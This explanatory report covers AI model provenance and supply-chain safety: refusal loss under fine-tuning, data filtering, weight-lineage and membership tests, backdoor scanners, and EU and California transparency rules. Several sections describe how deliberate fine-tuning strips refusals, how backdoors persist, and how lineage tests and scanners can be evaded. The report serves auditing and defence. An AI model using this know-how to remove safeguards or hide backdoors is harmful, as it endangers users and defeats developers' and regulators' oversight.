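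O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2023), who argue that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. If so, further training only has to disturb the wrapper. According to O'Brien and colleagues, deliberate attempts to remove existing safeguards consistently succeed within several hundred training steps. A small company that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer enquiries, 16 at a time, takes 625 steps to go through its data once. That is enough steps to do harm, although customer enquiries should weaken the model's refusals far less than data chosen to remove them.

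Deliberate training removes a model's refusals almost completely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded a copy of gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

The appliance firm can't infer from these results how many refusals its own assistant has lost, because O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge in models that had never learned to refuse, and Wallace and colleagues removed refusals on purpose. The loss in an ordinary derived model can range from negligible to severe, depending on the data and the length of the fine-tuning. The firm could easily measure its own loss by giving the same few hundred harmful requests to the original release and to its own version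 and comparing the refusal rates, then repeating the test after quantization.

### Filtered data as lasting protection

If abilities from pretraining persist, a developer can try to keep a model from ever acquiring the dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of the models they first removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A more selective version also used a small model to check flagged documents before deleting them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

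The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about dangerous biology, the subject removed from their training data. In the harder of the two test formats, which did not list possible answers, they scored no better than chance. Their general knowledge was unaffected. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia articles did not restore their knowledge of dangerous biology.

The team then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as safeguards added in post-training had lasted. This protection would very probably survive the appliance firm's chain of suppliers, because fine-tuning for customer service would not supply the missing knowledge.

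Wallace and colleagues got a much weaker result with gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers removed refusals from gpt-oss and compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performs about as well in general but was trained without the cut, after removing its refusals too. The two models scored about the same on biology, so halving those datasets had no substantial effect.

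The two findings are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost everything on a subject, whereas OpenAI removed only half of its biology data. A model trained on 50 documents containing a fact instead of 100 will probably still learn it. The OpenAI comparison is also less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data, while O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without the filter. However, their models do not prove that filtering works at the scale of commercial ones.

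These models were not trained to compete with the best models of their size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

An application that searches the web or a document collection can also supply information that filtering removed from the training data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions together with a passage that contained the answer, the models answered well. Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with a web browser and a budget of millions of dollars, while O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. A strict filter also deletes many harmless documents, which could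 make a model less useful to a biology laboratory but would hardly affect its use in an appliance shop.

### From laboratory models to products

Most of this evidence comes from models that nobody uses outside research. Zhang, Souly, Hu, O'Brien and their colleagues trained their own models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Other experiments used commercial or public releases (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and gpt-oss), but the researchers introduced the fault or removed the safeguard themselves. None of the researchers traced a backdoor from a public web page to a commercial product, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

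The evidence from models in use is strongest for the loss of refusals, because so many people modifying models have deliberately removed them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the closest to a real case of harmful training data reaching users, although the effect of the abuse images in LAION-5B remains unclear.

Laboratory experiments could understate or overstate the danger of backdoors in products. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, and the most capable models are far larger than the ones they tested. But their reinforcement learning used only 200 training tasks, and commercial developers may train for much longer and on more varied data. Many developers also train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this phase on backdoors is unknown. Their experiment ended with the developer's finished agent, so it does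 not cover later fine-tuning by another company or quantization.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment at full scale. Training Hu and colleagues' largest model took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 2,600 times as many, and a proper comparison also requires a clean copy. A large developer could reduce the computation by starting from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did for some of their tests. It could plant a harmless backdoor, such as one that makes the model answer with a fixed nonsense word, and run its full post-training on both the altered copy and the clean one. Independent developers could then fine-tune, merge and quantize both, and test after each step whether the word still appears.

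The question about refusals would be much easier to answer, because the models already exist. Researchers could take a random sample of popular derived models from a hub, leave out those whose makers removed the refusals on purpose, and give each model and its parent the same harmful requests. The results would show how often, and by how much, ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals in models that people download. The main obstacle would be models whose hub pages don't name the parent, because researchers might not know which model to compare them with.

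## What a model reveals about its origins and hidden faults

A deployer without records can still examine the model. If the appliance firm suspects that the model its supplier claims to have built is a copy of someone else's, it can compare the two models' weights. It can also test whether the model learned from particular texts, or search it for planted behaviour. If such examinations were reliable, firms would depend much less on what developers disclose or prove. At present, they work well for tracing ancestry when the tester has both sets of weights, less well for identifying training data, and worst for finding deliberately hidden faults.

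### How weight comparison works

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights. Two models that start from different random weights end up with almost unrelated ones, even if they learn from the same data. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's trained weights and usually stays close to them. The simplest test for this relationship treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

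This test is easy to fool. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order, so someone can reorder them without changing any of the model's answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, propose a comparison that reordering does not affect. A language model consists of blocks, each of which adds corrections to the signal passing through it. For one of these corrections, a matrix *W*ᵢₙ carries the signal into the hidden units and another, *W*ₒᵤₜ, carries it back out. The method multiplies the two:

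*M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ

If *P* is the matrix that reorders the units, *W*ᵢₙ becomes *PW*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ becomes *W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix *I*, the product is still *M*.

Unrelated models also have something in common here, because training tends to give *M* a component that is simply a multiple of *I*. The method subtracts it:

*E* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of *M*, and *d* is the number of rows in *M*. The remainder *E* is the block's "residual signature". The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching blocks.

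Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's Llama 2 7B with three known descendants and with seven models that other developers had trained independently using the same architecture. Among the descendants, a chat version and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996, while CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further, scored 0.336. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. In tests on much smaller models, quantized copies scored 0.999, so the appliance firm's 4-bit file would probably still match its parent.

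The method requires both models' weights, and the models must have the same number of blocks and the same width. It can't show which model came first. A pair counts as related if it scores higher than every known independent model. With *n* such models, the formal guarantee is only that the probability of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or 12.5% for seven models. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 suggests that the true rate is far lower, but many architectures don't have even seven independent models for comparison.

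Deliberate evasion may also require only a fairly small loss of performance. In one experiment on small models, an attacker lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss in the model's performance. Pushing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

### Cisco's toolkit and its four errors

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Chang and colleagues used to study NVIDIA's models, is free software that runs on an ordinary processor. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes its five measurements. Two compare the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The other three compare the small layers that keep signals at a steady size, how the size of the weights varies with depth, and a sample of the weights. The kit combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. It ignores the tokenizer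 (the program that cuts text into tokens) because unrelated models often share one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. The published rates imply that it missed three related pairs and matched one unrelated pair. It found every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy. According to Help Net Security, all four errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a four-layer one, though that explains the misses better than the false match.

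One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. The kit's scan mode compares a model with about 150 known base models, so a 1.8% chance of a false match in each comparison would produce an average of 2.7 false matches per scan. The real number is probably lower, since Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs in its test. Still, a firm should treat a match as a reason to investigate. Chang and colleagues likewise want documents, checks of the saved weights or an authoritative outside analysis before anyone declares two models related.

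### An exact test for independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the arbitrary order of hidden units to calculate the exact probability of a false match. If two models are unrelated, unit 500 in one is no more likely to resemble the other's unit 500 than its unit 3,000. If one descends from the other, units with the same number usually still match.

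The test pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely their numbers match. Since every order of the units was equally likely at the start, the researchers can calculate the p-value, which is the probability that unrelated models would match this well by chance. They don't need a collection of independent models or any information about the training data. They only have to assume that the training software treated all hidden units alike, as standard software does.

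The team tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the descendants, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

Reordering the units defeats the exact test, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second version. Anyone who reorders the units has to change two matrices in the same way, so this version matches the units once with each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. Nobody can prove an error rate for this version, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs matched what chance would predict.

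The second version also works on models of different sizes and on single layers. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A buyer could therefore use it to find borrowed parts in an otherwise new model.

### Ancestry from outputs alone

A company that rents a model can't inspect its weights, so it has to rely on the model's answers. Simply measuring how similar two models' answers are is a poor way to tell whether one descends from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models' predictions differed from each other. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports that fingerprints based on outputs are sensitive to the randomness in text generation and that paraphrasing can defeat them. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large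 Language Models* (2026), most existing ancestry tests use thresholds that worked in earlier experiments but give no statistical guarantee.

Some newer methods need little from the suspected copy. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that uses the original model's scores for possible next tokens but needs only ordinary text from the suspected copy. The test assumes that the provider won't recognise the questions or change the answers, which is reasonable if the provider has lost its records but not if it is hiding something.

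The best statistical guarantee comes from the order in which a model saw its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. A developer that has kept its training order can measure how well a suspected copy predicts each text, and check whether it predicts the later ones better. Because developers normally shuffle their data at random, a model with no connection to that training run should do better on the later texts only by chance, and the probability of a false match can again be calculated exactly.

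The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. If the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 texts give a result only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 standard error from zero, which could easily be chance. A million texts give 10 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10²² tries. A million texts of 64 tokens each contain 64 million tokens, but comparison with a similar but independent model can reduce the number needed about tenfold.

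Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For all but six, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Evasion was possible, but in the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Researchers have also tried to identify a model from text it had written, without being able to query it. One method repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the text best fits the version trained in the real order. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. A few social media posts would therefore rarely be enough evidence to accuse anyone.

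| Ancestry test | What the tester needs | Errors in the main trial | What defeats or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual signatures (Thakur and Khoury) | Both sets of weights, in the same shape | None among 10 models compared with Llama 2 7B | Very long further training, heavy pruning, deliberate suppression |
| Model Provenance Kit (Cisco) | Both sets of weights | 3 of 55 related pairs missed, 1 of 56 unrelated pairs matched | Large changes to the architecture or vocabulary |
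| Exact independence test (Zhu and colleagues) | Both sets of weights, in the same shape | None among 210 pairs | Reordered hidden units |
| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The original's training order and many answers from the suspect | Weaker evidence for 6 of over 40 fine-tunes | Fine-tuning that badly damages the model |

The appliance firm could run either of the first two tests on its own file if it knows which parent to compare it with. Only the base model's developer, or someone it has given its data to, could run the last test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to publish all their data could disclose the order of a harmless part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

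Developers can also plant an identifying watermark in a model before release. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off watermarks that depend on special software for generating text. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but Thakur and Khoury cite a survey of image classifiers in which none reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Models already in circulation without a watermark can't be given one retroactively.

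### Why distillation escapes these tests

A distilled student usually starts from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the teacher's doesn't reveal that the two are related. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent of its teacher, as do Thakur and Khoury. Cisco counts formal distillation as descent, but not training on another model's synthetic data. The narrower definition may be right for a copyright or licence dispute about copied weights, but it is too narrow for a deployer worried about inherited faults, because Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially constructed backdoors passed from teacher to student. A firm that finds no match between two models' weights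 therefore can't conclude that a fault in one is absent from the other.

### Three disputes over ancestry

Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming a base model. A user then found, in data from the service, a model name that referred to Kimi. Cursor acknowledged that it had started from Kimi K2.5, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and had added a great deal of its own training. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Help Net Security also describes Composer 2 as partly built on Kimi. Cursor had not published the weights, so outsiders could not have compared them with Kimi's. They learned of the model's origin from the leaked name before any statistical test showed it.

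In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used statistical evidence to claim that Huawei had developed its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights (which determine how a model relates words to one another) were spread in each layer, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had further trained another company's model, although it acknowledged using some open-source code. Pangu's developers also objected that the same measure gave high values for other pairs of models.

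That objection is serious because, if the spread of the weights rises steadily with depth in most language models, any two of them will show a strong correlation, just as the heights of any two growing children do. HonestAGI needed to show how rarely unrelated models reach a correlation of 0.927. No independent party appears to have resolved the dispute, and the published correlation is too weak as evidence to settle it.

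A similar claim in South Korea turned out to be wrong. The government was running a contest to develop national AI models, and independence from foreign models was one of the criteria. In January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, claimed that the contestant Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a GLM model by the Chinese company Z.ai. His evidence was that the two models had nearly identical weights in their normalisation layers, the small layers that keep signals at a steady size. Upstage then showed its training records and intermediate checkpoints at a public session. He apologised, and Upstage stayed in the contest.

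Simple arithmetic shows how such a mistake can happen. Normalisation weights are mostly positive numbers of similar size. Two unrelated lists of numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 have an expected cosine similarity of about

1² / (1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96.

A value that would be overwhelming evidence for most weights is therefore almost no evidence for these. For the same reason, Thakur and Khoury subtract the component that all models share.

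In the same contest, Naver, which the government dropped from the programme, was accused of using weights from Qwen to process images. It acknowledged this but argued that it was a sensible technical choice. Comparing weights could show that Naver had used the component, but not how much borrowing a national model should be allowed to contain.

These cases suggest that developers benefit from keeping records. Upstage could clear itself quickly because it had saved its checkpoints, whereas Huawei's denial left outsiders with two competing interpretations of a correlation.

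### Whether a model learned from a particular text

A membership inference test is a way to judge whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tester measures how well the model predicts the text and often compares the result with that of a reference model. If the model predicts the text unusually well, the tester infers that the text was in the training data. Most such tests require the model's probabilities for each token, which many commercial services don't provide.

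The main difficulty in testing whether a model was trained on a text is deciding whether it predicts the text unusually well, because some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. To claim a false positive rate of 1%, the tester has to know how models of the same kind score when they were not trained on the text. That requires a model trained in the same way on the same data, except for that text. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr made this argument in 2024 and concluded that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. For a large base model, the comparison would mean repeating a training run that cost millions.

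Testers often substitute other texts for the missing model. A newspaper might compare its articles from 2023, which the developer could have copied, with articles from after the model's release. But the newer articles mention new people and events, so the model would probably predict them less well even if it had never seen the older ones.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, give an example of the opposite error. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors from the website HealthCareMagic. They applied a common membership test, in which a lower score indicates training data, to these conversations and to artificial ones written by ChatGPT. When the model had been trained on paraphrases of the real conversations, the real conversations scored 0.411 on average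 and the artificial ones 0.115, so the test wrongly pointed to the artificial ones as the training data. The researchers attribute this to artificial conversations being simpler and easier to predict.

Tests of a whole dataset can detect much weaker signals than tests of a single text. Suppose training on a text improves the model's prediction of it by only 0.05 standard deviations (an invented figure). For one text, random variation hides the effect. The average over 10,000 texts lies 0.05 × √10,000 = 5 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence. But a larger sample also magnifies the statistical significance of any systematic difference between the dataset and the comparison texts, so it can make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

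Dataset inference avoids this bias if the owner randomly sets aside part of the dataset before publishing the rest. Both parts then contain the same kind of text, so any difference in how well the model predicts them must come from training or chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the owner must keep the reserved part secret, since a developer could otherwise train on it too and erase the difference.

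Huang and colleagues propose a test for owners who have made no such preparation. They collect text from the suspected model without suggesting a subject, then compare its vocabulary and meaning with the owner's dataset. They reason that a trainer who wants the benefit of the data can't remove everything distinctive about it. In the medical example, words such as "ChatDoctor" remained common in the model's answers after paraphrasing and even distillation. They report that the test outperformed existing methods on medical and legal data.

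This may be useful to a company that suspects a competitor of fine-tuning on its customer conversations. But the auditor still needs a suitable independent dataset for comparison. If two clinics use the same software and standard phrases, a model trained on one clinic's conversations may also resemble the other's. The method also applies to fine-tuning on a specialised dataset, which affects a model much more strongly than one source among thousands in pretraining.

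An owner who plans ahead can get exact probabilities by writing 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, choosing one at random and publishing only that one. If a developer never copied the page, its model has a one in 1,000 chance of predicting the published version better than the other 999. Repeating this with many sentences would give stronger evidence. The random choice replaces the missing comparison model, but it can't help with books or photographs that developers copied years ago.

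The training-order test uses randomness in the same way, and it exposed an error in a well-known model's documentation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published some Pythia models trained on the original version of a dataset called the Pile and others trained on a version without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that pythia-2.8b-deduped, supposedly trained on the version without duplicates, matched the training order of the original, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had used this model for years to study how training works. Outsiders could correct the record only because EleutherAI had published its data and the order in which it was used.

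### How rare faults escape random testing

Suppose a fault appears on one prompt in a million, and a tester tries 100,000 prompts chosen at random. The probability of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

So the tester will miss it more than nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of finding it, they would need about three million prompts, and a person or program would have to recognise the bad answer among the responses.

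Whether such a fault matters depends on how it arises. If the appliance firm's customers ask 10,000 questions a month, an accidental fault at this rate would appear about once in eight years. In a service that receives 10 million questions a day, it would appear about ten times a day. If the fault is a backdoor, its frequency in ordinary use doesn't matter, because an attacker who knows the trigger can produce the bad behaviour at any time, even though a billion random prompts might never contain that trigger.

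### Scanners for backdoors

A scanner looks for the trigger, or signs that one exists, without waiting for it to appear by chance. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described one for open-weight language models. Because models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then searches them for possible triggers and checks whether any of these change the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. It needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger.

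Microsoft cautioned that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and won't find every kind. A backdoor that makes a model insert varied security holes into code is therefore much harder to detect than one that always produces the same sentence. Triggers made of ordinary text, such as the company name in Hu and colleagues' experiment, may also be harder to distinguish from normal content than a strange string of characters. After a clean scan, a deployer can be less suspicious of a model but can't rule out a backdoor.

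False alarms would be a problem for a model hub. Suppose one in 10,000 of Hugging Face's three million models contained a backdoor, and a scanner detected 90% of those but flagged 1% of clean models (only the number of models is a real figure). The scanner would find 270 of the 300 backdoored models and raise about 30,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The hub would need a second, more precise test before it removed anything. The appliance firm could use the same scanner more easily, because it could choose another model after an alarm.

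### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Subliminal traits, which pass from one model to another through apparently unrelated text, are hard to test for because testers don't know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't require them to guess it.

The tester has one teacher model write training data for several different tasks, such as summarising news and solving maths problems. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and record how the weights change. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, whereas skills such as arithmetic will matter more for some tasks than for others. The method therefore looks for a direction of change that is consistent across tasks. It calculates

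*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹*Δ̄*,

where *Δ̄* is the average change in the weights and *S* measures how the changes vary from task to task. In a simple case, this amounts to dividing each average by its variance. If a trait contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01, its result is 100. If a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4, its result is only 1.25, so the smaller but steadier trait dominates.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks and a teacher model they had instructed to prefer a certain animal. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine. Removing it from the model's weights eliminated the preference and left performance on the task almost unchanged. When they changed the weights along this direction by five to eight times the normal amount, the model mentioned the animal even when asked questions such as what the capital of France is.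 A tester who had not suspected a preference for owls would therefore still see owls mentioned in the answers.

The method always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to judge what the exaggerated model is doing. It also assumes that the trait appears consistently in all the datasets, that the model doesn't need it for the tasks, and that the tasks differ enough. The researchers argue that an inconsistent trait would be less dangerous because the student would not reliably acquire it. That is plausible for preferences but not for backdoors, which are dangerous because they appear only under certain conditions. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, only animal preferences in one model.

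The appliance firm would also struggle to get the access this requires, because it has one finished model and may never learn which teacher wrote the training examples. But if its supplier still has the teacher, the supplier can generate several datasets and run the test before it sells the model.

### Trials that would settle the question

Most published results come from researchers who tested their own methods on models whose history they already knew. A blind trial would be more convincing. An independent organiser could collect models with secret but documented histories, including merged, pruned, distilled and deliberately disguised ones, and ask each team to identify the related pairs. To show with 95% confidence that a test wrongly matches fewer than one unrelated pair in 1,000, the organiser would need about 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches. Seventy-eight independently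 trained models would provide that many pairs, but each model would appear in 77 of them, so the evidence would be weaker than if every pair used different models.

For training data, a developer would have to train pairs of models that differ only in whether their training included a certain dataset. Ai2 or another developer with open data could do this for small models at a reasonable cost and let outsiders guess which model in each pair was trained on the dataset. If the tests failed on these small models, courts would have little reason to accept them as evidence about larger ones.

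A trial of backdoor scanners would need one team to plant harmless backdoors in some models and leave others clean, and a second team to look for them without knowing how many there were. The models should go through fine-tuning and quantization before the search, as they would before reaching a deployer. The trial could measure how often scanners miss the kinds of backdoor the first team planted, but an attacker might invent a kind that neither team had considered.

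## Whether rules reach models that receive little vetting

Outsiders can't yet work out most of a model's history from the model itself, so deployers depend on rules that make developers, modifiers and hubs supply the missing records. The EU's training-data summary rule and California's AB 2013 have been in force long enough to compare what they require with what developers have published.

### The EU summary in its first year

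The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes in full what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had written about the training data of their newest models, and each passage is one short paragraph. OpenAI's mentions public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers, which would describe the training data of almost any chatbot. All three companies had acknowledged the duty by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice.

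Open Future suspects that each company was waiting for another to publish first, and that none wanted to admit how similar their data is. If the large developers have all collected nearly everything public on the web, their lists of scraped domains will be much alike and would hardly help a deployer choose between models.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 for the required public summaries of training content. They used search engines and checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports, starting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, but found no summaries from these six. They then used an index of open-source models to find four summaries from other developers. They also graded a data document Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model, although they were not sure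 Microsoft meant it as the required summary.

### How the summaries were graded

The researchers, whose work Mozilla supported, divided the Commission's template into 242 checks. Each check scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or useless, and important checks carry more weight. In a hypothetical example where the list of domains counts double, a developer that names its crawlers, gives only a vague collection period and omits the list would score (1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 4, or 37.5%, on these three items.

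Each check covers one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score. The researchers averaged the results by section and then for the whole document, and converted them into grades from A+ to F. They counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer information, but left out fields that did not apply.

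| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) reports that four of the five documents passed. Microsoft's failed partly because it answered a question about the use of public data by saying that the company follows all relevant laws on personal information.

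Small differences between grades mean little. SmolLM3's summary has five section scores for usefulness that average about 70%, but the paper reports 86% overall, so the sections presumably aren't weighted equally. The grades also apply to the document, not the training. Bria AI got full marks for transparency in six of eight sections because it declared that it had used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. The researchers could not check that declaration against the training data.

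### After enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides imposing fines, the Commission can now evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to count summaries. Its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) provides the August figures, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, provides the December figures.

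| Date | Summaries found | Summaries graded | Models that seemed to lack a required summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

All six developers that had published nothing in January have now published at least one summary. At least five did so by 7 August, more than two weeks before the AI Office sent its first formal requests. The prospect of fines therefore seems to have been enough to get documents published.

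Coverage has not improved since August, when the lab had found summaries for 66% of the models on its lists (39 of 59). In December the figure was 63% (80 of 126), perhaps partly because the lab now looks at more models. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, including several for old Phi models. Developers of models released before August 2025 still have time to comply, and the European Commission lets them leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable. The lab's preliminary list of models without a summary includes gpt-oss, four of IBM's newer Granite models and 14 models from Google.

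Most of the published summaries are vague. Only ten of the 64 graded by December got a B or better on both scales, and none of those ten came from the six leading developers. Every summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions they had used, so readers can't check whether a particular page was in the data. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main domains. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention child sexual abuse material in its section on removing illegal content, although outsiders would probably look for that first, since such material was found in the LAION-5B dataset.

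A developer can get a low grade without breaking the law, because the method also penalises missing optional fields. But the missing domains and dataset versions are a serious weakness. The AI Act's summary is meant to help rights holders enforce their rights, and without these details they can't tell where to begin.

### Requests, complaints and penalties

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on 26 August. Some of the requests concerned safety and security. According to Mondaq, others went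 to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives "more than 30" as the total for both kinds of request. The Commission has not named the companies, though Borak places them in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Such a request is an early step. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, and it can test the model itself if the answer doesn't settle the matter. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of the rules as still to come. The Commission seems not to have fined anyone for a missing or inadequate summary by early December, which is not surprising after four months. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)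 reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct faults to outnumber large fines in the first year.

The AI Office employs about 125 people. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes Pandit and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, as saying it needs more staff. Complaints from outside could make up for some of this, but the public complaint tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so a photographer who finds a summary useless can't use the tool. Companies that build a system on someone else's model have their own channel for such complaints, and employees and contractors of AI providers can report violations anonymously. The appliance firm in the earlier example could perhaps use the companies' channel, but it would first have to know which developer's summary to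 complain about.

### What developers posted in California

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted under AB 2013. OpenAI's is short and lists the same general sources as its model cards. Google published one statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic tried to cover all the required topics and gave some details of how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

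The documents may still comply with the law. Early versions of AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets, but after industry objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and accepted ranges instead of exact numbers. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that California's attorney general can act against violations only through the state's general law on unfair competition, and is not required to do so.

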